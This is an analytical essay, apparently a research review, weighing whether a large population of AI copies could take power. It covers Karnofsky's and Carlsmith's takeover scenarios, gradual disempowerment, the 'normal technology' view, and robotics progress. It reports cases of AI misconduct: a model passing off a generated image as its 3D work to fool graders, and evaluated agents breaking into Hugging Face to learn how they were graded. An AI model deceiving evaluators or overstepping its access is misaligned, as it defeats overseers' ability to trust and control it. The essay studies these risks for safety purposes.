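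The way models scale is also a reason to expect many copies, whatever the exact inputs. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation used to train it. If training takes *C* operations, the number of copies that the same computers can run is proportional to *C*/√*C* = √*C*. With a hundred times as much training computation, each copy needs ten times as much computation to run, but the computers used for training can run ten times as many copies. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used this reasoning to estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

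More recent estimates are based on existing computers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million for OpenAI alone in 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the same method would give 47 to 70 million worldwide. Much of the gap is probably because the blog post assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second all day, which is 12 times the human thinking speed in Epoch AI's calculation.

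Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If total capacity grew at the same rate, 70 million copies would become 300 million in under two years, and 6.8 million would reach that number in about four. Both dates fall well before 2036. But companies would not use all of this capacity to run copies. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use only 5% to 10% of its computing power to run the AIs that do its research, and 35% for their experiments.

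So Karnofsky's number of copies looks reasonable, and perhaps late. Whether each copy could do a remote worker's job is much less certain.

### What the copies can do from a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 240 projects that human professionals, most of them Upwork freelancers, had already completed. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone or a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

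In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%. Some of the failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew floor plans that did not match the sketches. The top score has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 16% |
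| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The February score comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. For the summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores, which are 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

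Part of the rise came from giving agents more time and resources. Many of the first agents had an hour, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. By the summer of 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with longer time limits and more software, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models.

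A score of 41.3% is still well short of "anything a human working remotely could do", and the index omits a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team, using the client's live systems or staying in an open-ended role. They also left out work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's place in search results. These omissions matter because Karnofsky's third step depends on finding allies, keeping their trust for months and managing what they do. An AI could earn fees by animating advertisements, and even score 100% on the index, without having been tested on those skills.

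The index leaves out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, so the 41.3% figure may understate how much ordinary online work an agent can handle. Even so, Brand and Burnham expect that if scores were high, people would delegate more tasks and spend more time checking them, and most jobs would change but not disappear. In Epoch AI's own office trial, none of six leading models met the standard for an employee, which fits that expectation.

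A population with no people in it would have trouble checking its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. When the judge marked GPT-5.5's work, it passed 17.9% of the projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture from an image generator along with a crude 3D model, a deception obvious only to someone who opens the model. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, and newer judges may do better. But a hundred million copies that overrated each other's work by a factor of two or three would waste a lot of effort before anyone outside pointed out the error.

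AIs can still make money by choosing jobs they do well. Trying all 240 projects at $2.34 an attempt would have cost about $560, and the few that Manus passed in 2025 were worth $1,720, so someone willing to discard the failures could have made a small profit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a coding task that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100.

Hundreds of millions of copies selling the same services would compete with each other and drive prices down towards the cost of electricity and chips. For each copy to earn far more than an average person, as Karnofsky imagines, the copies would have to find an enormous variety of things to sell. They would also need someone else's bank account to receive the money.

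### A population on another planet

Some people ask how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. Karnofsky compares such AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and therefore about a large population of AIs.

The comparison works well against the idea that someone who can reach us only through a screen must be harmless. The people on the other planet have no physical presence here either, and few readers will feel safe because of that. But people can worry about an enemy and still expect to beat it. The outcome would depend on whether three assumptions behind the comparison hold.

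The analogy with another planet assumes that its people share a single purpose. A real planet of billions would contain factions, and some of its people would rather trade with us or warn us. AIs might be more united, since copies of one model could share the same goals, but many AIs will run on different models and work for rival companies and governments. Karnofsky stipulates that they cooperate anyway, and published responses to the essay have questioned how much this leaves unexplained. To act together, hundreds of millions of copies would need an up-to-date picture of the world and some way to agree on a plan and revise it. Coordinating like this would be difficult in itself, and people would probably see early, clumsy versions of it.

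It also assumes that the attackers can keep their plans quiet for long enough. Having more minds helps less with this than one might expect. Suppose that each attempt to gain some foothold has a chance *s* of succeeding unnoticed and a chance *d* of being discovered, and that the first discovery puts an end to the whole campaign. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

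With *s* at 1% and *d* at 4%, this is one in five, whether ten copies are trying or ten million. Extra copies make the attempts happen sooner, but they improve the odds only if they help plan each attempt better. Karnofsky would reject the assumption that one discovery is enough. He expects scattered incidents that do not cause the world to stop using AI, and if he is right, the number of copies matters much more.

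A large AI population would also need a lot of electricity, which would make it harder to hide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the power of the computers that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts. If 44% of that power went to running models, the same share used in the estimate of 7 million workers, each worker needed about 120 watts. At that rate, a hidden population of a million would need about 120 megawatts. This is very rough, and more efficient models would need less. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could house a huge population in a fairly small space, possibly underground, but they would still need a source of electricity. He also suggests, more plausibly, that they would leave the computers in plain sight and disguise what the computers were doing.

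Finally, we can learn little from the comparison about how people would respond. If another planet attacked us over the internet, we could cut the connection. AIs are in one way easier to stop, because their computers are on Earth and belong to companies that answer to governments. Karnofsky agrees that people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, which is why the AIs in his scenario need somewhere safe before they act openly. He compares this to the lead-up to a revolution, when there are warning signs but peace can turn to fighting very quickly.

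### The years before 2036

Karnofsky set his example around 2036 and wrote almost nothing in the essay about the fourteen years before then. Critics have found several problems with this gap, though some still think the conclusion is plausible.

One is cost. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of what the world produced that year. Prices would have to fall a hundredfold for the run to cost $100 billion. Any government able to help pay for it would probably want a say in how the AI was used.

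Rivalry between countries could also change how AIs are used and housed. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. If each side thought the other might get a decisive advantage from human-level AI, both might use it for military work and resources before commercial research, and the leader might have only six months to two years before others caught up. Both sides might also put their research in hardened sites with separate power supplies and isolated staff. That would make the AIs harder for outsiders to reach, but it would also give them the kind of protected headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire for themselves.

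Another criticism is that several hundred million new workers would be hard to put to use. A trading firm that suddenly received a million extra staff would have to invent jobs for them and a hierarchy to run them, and most of them would get in each other's way. This objection has weakened since 2022. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and ten thousand agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem. But Karnofsky's population is about 30,000 times larger than that, and even well-organised workers would have to take a new medicine or machine through prototypes, trials and approval before it became a product. A company with good ideas could borrow against them in the meantime, so these delays would probably hold up its factories more than its funding.

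The number 300 million may not matter much to the argument, because a smaller population could grow if it found a way to earn money and rent computers. Without a way to do that, even a larger population would only be copies running on someone else's servers.

### Turning one ability into another

The argument therefore depends mostly on conversion, the idea that an agent with enough of one ability can use it to get the others. A chapter on this in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes six "cognitive superpowers", which Karnofsky summarises as improving AI, breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, creating wealth, planning strategy and developing technology such as weapons. An AI might start with only one or two. If it was very good at persuasion, it could get human researchers to improve the rest of its abilities. If it was good at making money, it could pay them to do so, and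 could also hire helpers to buy or build equipment.

People do this all the time, so the claim is clearly true to some extent. But each exchange needs a willing second party, and most also need a legal identity, an address or a signature. Bostrom's list also mixes abilities that are close to pure thinking, such as strategy, with ones that already include success in the world, such as the ability to "quickly generate vast wealth", which requires someone to pay the AI.

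Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, goes through the exchanges more carefully. Joseph Carlsmith, then also at Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that are better than the best humans at some powerful kind of work, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He argues that many different goals would give such a system a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost anything. He then asks what it would need and what could get in its way:

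| What the system needs | How it might get it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Trade, investment, theft or influence over rich people | Where it starts, and who is competing with it |
| Computing power | Buying, renting, manufacturing or breaking in | High demand, security, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars |
| Human labour | Payment, promises, persuasion or threats | How willing people are, and what jobs they hold |
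| Machines | Control of automated factories, vehicles and laboratories | How much of the economy runs without people |
| New technology | Its own research | Laboratories, workers and time for physical experiments |

Carlsmith includes this list partly to show that wanting power is very different from getting it. He also notes that outperforming the best individual workers does not mean outperforming the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. How far a break-in gets, for example, depends on the defences at the time, which may be much better than today's.

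Carlsmith is more hopeful than Karnofsky about how people would respond. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, and a serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Countries have held back from human cloning, and from nuclear power after accidents, despite the potential profit. But he also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about it by the 1980s. Systems might also learn to avoid getting caught, so fewer incidents would not necessarily mean less danger. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Both estimates also depend on whether anyone builds such systems and whether those systems seek power, so they do not measure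 how likely an AI would be to succeed once it tried.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think we can predict that people would lose to such a mind without predicting how, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves. That is reasonable in chess, where both players start with the same pieces and the champion has won thousands of games. But an AI in a data centre starts with almost no means of acting in the physical world, and how much it could gain is what is in dispute. Another weakness of the comparison is that its defenders can answer any obstacle someone names by saying that a cleverer mind would get past it. Carlsmith is more cautious. He warns against confidently ruling out what such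 systems could do, but he also sees an important difference between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and says we should not assume that they will have every physically possible ability.

### Amodei on AIs without bodies

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, takes up the missing bodies directly. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. If this "country of geniuses" chose to take over the world, he thinks it would have a fairly good chance. He calls the fact that it has no physical form the "best possible counterargument", and gives four answers in two sentences and a footnote:

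- The AIs could take control of robotic equipment that already exists, such as self-driving cars.
- They could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots.
- They might not need a physical presence, because people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met.
- They could manipulate large numbers of people, or simply pay them.

This is very brief for an objection he rates so highly. The answers about robots depend on how many robots exist and how fast factories can make more, and he gives no figures for either. His definition of powerful AI even allows that the physical world's response time may limit what the AI can do.

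His point about strangers works best for an AI that already speaks for an organisation people recognise. A soldier may never meet the general whose orders she follows, and a warehouse worker may never meet the company's owner, but they act because the instruction comes from an army or an employer. They would probably ignore the same words from an unknown sender. Payment doesn't depend on this recognition, since a stranger's money is worth as much as anyone's, but somebody still has to be able to send it.

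Amodei thinks the key question is what the AIs would choose to do, and he does not think that hostile AI is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He also defines his "country of geniuses" as having internet access and being able to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, but somebody has to grant it that access.

Karnofsky's main scenario begins in a similar way. He expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He also expects people to put AIs into company decision-making, robots and perhaps military equipment long before any conflict. He gives only a few paragraphs to another scenario, in which people are more careful and run only a handful of AIs, and a single system would have to escape, find a few human allies and build up from almost nothing.

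## The case that people will hand over the reach

If companies and governments put AIs to work because it pays, as Karnofsky expects, an AI can get physical reach through its job, without having to escape, deceive anyone or find allies. For example, an AI in charge of a company's purchasing can fill a warehouse by sending an email, because it orders on the company's authority and the company's employees do the physical work.

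In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of where this could lead. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their own societies through a long series of small steps, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI trying to take power.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures provide much of what people want. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, so an institution that badly neglects people eventually stops functioning. An army, for example, needs willing soldiers, and an ideology needs living believers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence benefits people more than their deliberate choices do, and that it is easy to overlook because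 no society has ever been without it.

Their argument from there is roughly this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply gives each institution a reason to use fewer people.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people lose that protection. They also lose much of what they steer with, such as wages to spend and work to withhold.
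4. A loss of influence in one part of society makes it harder to keep influence in the others.

The second step relies on ordinary incentives. Training a person takes years, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but almost nothing comparable for AI. A company that has a person approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Governments worry about falling behind other governments, and they may also like officials who never take bribes or build their own following. AI companions offer individuals patience and affection they may struggle to find elsewhere.

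Expecting AI to take over a job adds to the pressure to hand it over. If people believe AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it and employers spend less on teaching it. By the time employers decide whether to use AI, there may be few trained people left to hire.

### The economy, the state and culture

Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee because customers pay them for it, and most customers have money because they work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, the money would stop going mainly to workers, and producers would serve whoever received it instead.

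Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In their severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Wages would be a poor warning sign. In a simple model that the paper adapts from economists' earlier work, wages rise while machines take over most tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

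The 60% figure covers both manual and mental work, but an AI equal to a million minds by itself replaces only the mental work. People who lay pipes or drive lorries would still earn wages and could still strike, and their work might become more valuable as mental work became cheaper. So the economic argument fully applies only if machines can do the physical work too.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also answer less to its citizens. Police and soldiers restrain a government too, because they can refuse orders and because a government that depends on them has to avoid mistreating their families. Automated surveillance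 and weapons would weaken both restraints. Elections might continue throughout, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

Rentier states support this argument only in part. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and its government still answers to its voters, so strong institutions can evidently survive a change in where a state gets its money. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its people as teachers, nurses and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

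Culture is the most speculative part of the case. Ideas have always spread through people, and a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, which roughly limited the harm an idea could do. AIs that write, recommend and read could keep such an idea spreading without a healthy community behind it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example, "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users shared its conversations widely, and the conversations entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did the sharing, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from model to model.

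Kulveit and colleagues see a risk in using one of these systems to protect people from another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, they argue, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The state might still treat them well, but they would have less to bargain with if it didn't.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve throughout this process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, because an economy in which most customers were losing their incomes might struggle to pay for the next generation of data centres, and unrest or a financial crisis could interrupt delegation well before it was complete.

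### Christiano's forerunner

Many of these ideas appear in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving things they can measure, but not much better at achieving what they want. Police could reduce reported crime without preventing any, by discouraging complaints. Investors could own shares in increasingly profitable companies and have no real influence, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they did. He doubted there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

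In the other half of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. At first they gain it by being useful and appearing harmless. Later, leaders may find that they have only formal authority. For example, a general gives an order to an automated force, nothing happens, and the attempt to respond fails in the same way.

Christiano says all of this might happen if researchers fail to make AIs that try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if researchers succeed. An AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its staff, and one that serves a government will help it govern without its citizens' consent. If they are right, an AI could acquire much reach without trying to, and testing each AI for bad intentions would not reveal the problem.

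### The case that people will keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). "Normal" here means that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its largest effects will take decades. The word isn't meant to be dismissive, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

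Their argument rests on splitting intelligence into "capability and power", in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Capability is what a system can do, and power is what its position allows it to change. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. In its account, the normal-technology view places institutions, incentives and rules between capability and power. These determine who uses an AI, for what, and under what limits. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume instead that enough capability brings power.

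They also expect each stage between a new method and its effects on society to take time. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lays out the stages:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users improve |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys |
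| Adaptation of organisations and society | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go slowly in handing work to AI where mistakes could do serious harm, and those are the places where delegation would give an AI the most reach. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to learn from real roads, and they could put more cars on the roads only as the cars became safer. Factories also had to reorganise their work before they got much from electricity, and passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

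Radiology is Narayanan's best example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists have some particular skill that AI lacks. If he is right, something other than capability is keeping people in the job, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But radiology is only one profession, and it has strong licensing rules, so it is weak evidence about purchasing or customer service.

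Narayanan and Kapoor expect that most human work will eventually consist of telling AIs what to do and keeping them under control. Lifland thinks this will be a short transitional period, after which AIs will supervise better than people do. An EA Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reads Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions now made by Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive. An executive who sets goals and approves summaries is in control in much the same sense that Christiano's investors own their companies. That control is real only if the executive can tell when the summaries are wrong.

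Others object to the historical comparison. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with past technologies. Unlike electricity, AI could manage the factory that installs it. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to a world with AI far beyond that of 2025, say they don't know what comes after it, and consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. So they offer evidence about how slowly people hand things over, but they don't try to say what people would do with an AI that equalled a million minds.

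### What the same writers think now

Kapoor and Narayanan have lost some of their confidence in institutions. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that known methods would have prevented this, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

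This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's original case more than they acknowledge. If caution slows delegation where errors could do serious harm, the companies that build the most capable systems should be among the most careful, and in this case they weren't. But the agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and people found out while the damage was still small. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their view that people will notice problems before they become catastrophic. They add that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies govern themselves.

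By November 2026 the disagreement about capability had narrowed a lot. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but say its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. An AI might find promising drugs much faster, but each would still need clinical trials that take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

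But they don't treat these delays as fixed. They want researchers to ask how drug trials could go faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If governments take this advice, they will remove some of the obstacles that now slow delegation. That would be more deliberate than the process Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it would also hand more reach to AI.

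### How much people have delegated so far

Four recent sets of figures are relevant to who is right about the pace. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports the Census Bureau's figures. Gallup published its figures in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), and McKinsey did so in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). Anthropic's figures come from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

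| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | A quarter, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that its model Claude led | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |

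None of these figures measures how much authority people have given AI. The Census Bureau counts a shop that writes its leaflets with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets an AI approve loans. Only about three in ten of Gallup's AI users use it every day. McKinsey's figure is about money, and a company's profit from AI doesn't show how much it lets AI decide.

Still, the first three figures fit the view that organisations change slowly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, but McKinsey found no increase in the share of companies reporting an effect on profits. Narayanan's slides show a similar contrast in an early estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

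Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring delegation and, by contrast, suggests that it can grow quickly. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic also knows its model better than any customer does, and much of its work is code, which is relatively easy to test. But if the figure is roughly right, organisational change does not have to take decades where the people in charge want it and can check the results. The estimate doesn't cover the power to sign contracts or hire people, which is different from leading research.

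Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs and how much money AIs spend unsupervised. Figures like these would show whether the 37% of companies where AI has had some effect on profits are using it as a better tool or have started to give up control. They would also include smaller transfers of authority, such as letting an agent shop through one's accounts.

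### One AI or many

If ten thousand companies let copies of the same model do their purchasing, the copies together might spend more than most governments. But each copy buys for its own company, many of them bargain against each other, and none can use another's budget, so no single agent has their combined reach.

Most accounts of gradual disempowerment describe it this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk that comes from many agents, not from a single agent or event. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with other automated companies because they are faster. Eventually these companies form a closed loop, a "production web", that nobody runs and that no longer needs people as workers or customers. People in this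 scenario have lost their influence over the economy, but no AI has gained the ability to direct it, so the scenario is not an example of one superintelligence acting as a million people.

Divided reach could come together in a few ways. The copies might share a purpose, as Karnofsky supposes, and find a way to coordinate. They might also fail together without sharing a purpose, by all making the same mistake at the same time. The most likely route may be through the developer. A company that can update every copy overnight could in principle change what all of them buy, and much of the combined reach would then belong to that company, or to a government that could give it orders. Using several suppliers would reduce this danger but would do little about the production web.

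### Taking it back

On paper, an organisation can withdraw authority from an AI whenever it likes. What it would cost to do so depends on what has happened in the meantime. Suppose an AI saves a company *b* a year, does *h* worth of harm to it a year, and would cost *s* to replace, including hiring and training people. A company that looks *T* years ahead gains by withdrawing the AI only if

(*h* − *b*)*T* > *s*

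Suppose the AI saves a company $2 million a year and the company plans over five years. While the old staff are still there and *s* is close to zero, the company should take the work back as soon as the harm passes $2 million a year. Once the staff have gone and replacing them would cost $10 million, it should tolerate up to $4 million a year, twice as much harm from the same AI.

Real companies would do worse than this, because *h* is hard to see. If the AI also writes the reports, managers may learn about the harm late or not at all, which is Christiano's worry about measurement. *h* also leaves out any harm to others. When a company replaces its staff with AI, it slightly weakens the link between work and income for everyone, but that harm never appears in its accounts.

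Even a trivial attachment to an AI makes it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI changed models, many users protested against the loss of GPT-4's "personality", and O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan calling such changes "a whole new switching cost". Those users had given the model no authority, and a hospital that had reorganised its wards around an AI would have much better reasons to object to losing it.

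Governments could require organisations to keep people who can do the work, or forbid AIs from making certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. This may be too pessimistic. Airlines pay to keep pilots in practice at flying by hand, and regulators in rival countries all require trained crews, largely because crashes are visible and passengers care about them. Slow losses of control over purchasing or hiring would be much less visible, so countries would find it harder to agree on similar rules for them.

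## Acting through robots, laboratories and other machines

People can give an AI control only of machines that exist, and the AI can use them only for jobs they are able to do. Figures for factory robots are good, while those for most other machines are rougher. Robot skill is improving so fast that results from the summer of 2026 are already out of date.

### How many machines there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9% more than in 2024 and more than double the number in 2018. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

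The world has about 5 million industrial robots, or one for every 720 of its roughly 3.6 billion workers. An AI equal to a million minds could have five robots for each mind if all the owners connected their robots to it. But nearly all of these robots are arms fixed in one place, so the AI could not send them to do work elsewhere.

Machines that move around are much scarcer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. Both numbers have probably grown since. The International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* reports a 24% rise in sales of professional service robots, which include cleaning and transport machines. Drones are far more numerous. Ukraine's government reported making more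 than two million in 2024. But people fly most of them, and a small drone can do little except observe, explode or carry light loads.

### Why most robots do one job

A traditional factory arm repeats a programmed path. It is fast and precise because engineers have arranged its surroundings so that each part arrives in the same position. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, an arm without a camera misses it. The gripper may also fit only that part. Connecting the arm to a superintelligence would improve its program, but the arm would still be fixed in place with the same gripper.

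To do general work, a robot must be able to look at an unfamiliar scene and decide how to move. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how researchers approached this. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but separate software had to carry out each step. Producing the movements turned out to be harder than planning them. The next year Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could turn a camera image and an instruction into gripper positions. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. The largest version produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

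People have often expected general-purpose robots too early. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. That record is a good reason to distrust forecasts, though it is little evidence against the results of tests that robots have already passed.

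### Passing the butter and fetching the ball

Two experiments from 2025 tested what language models could do with a simple robot. *Butter-Bench*, by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025), used a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, to test planning and common sense without testing dexterity. The model had to find packages near the door, work out which one held butter, take it to someone and wait until they had picked it up. It got five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

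The people averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and GPT-5 averaged 30%. A version of Gemini tuned for robots did worse than the ordinary one. In one task the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. No model succeeded at this, though the people always did. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 turned several times to get a better view of a bag, then wrote "I'm lost!" and abandoned the task.

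These results are over a year old, and the models in them are several generations behind. Anthropic's Project Fetch experiment gives a better idea of how quickly things changed, because the company ran it twice. In August 2025, eight researchers with no robotics expertise formed two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Claude could not do the job alone then, because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

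Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, without a team. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

A researcher still plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Claude moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it in roughly the right direction, but couldn't correct the ball's course as it rolled, and did not fetch it. People with a hand controller learned to make these corrections after some practice. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage the task with more time and better supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had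 already written a program that worked.

The large gain was in writing software to use the robot, which is close to pure thinking. The model failed when it had to keep adjusting to a moving object.

### Language models take over the arms

Until the late summer of 2026, language models did badly when they controlled robot arms directly. In Anthropic's tests, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks this way, but did far better when they supervised a control program trained on robot data. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and roboticists found that it could guide an arm by itself, although OpenAI had sold it mainly for computer work.

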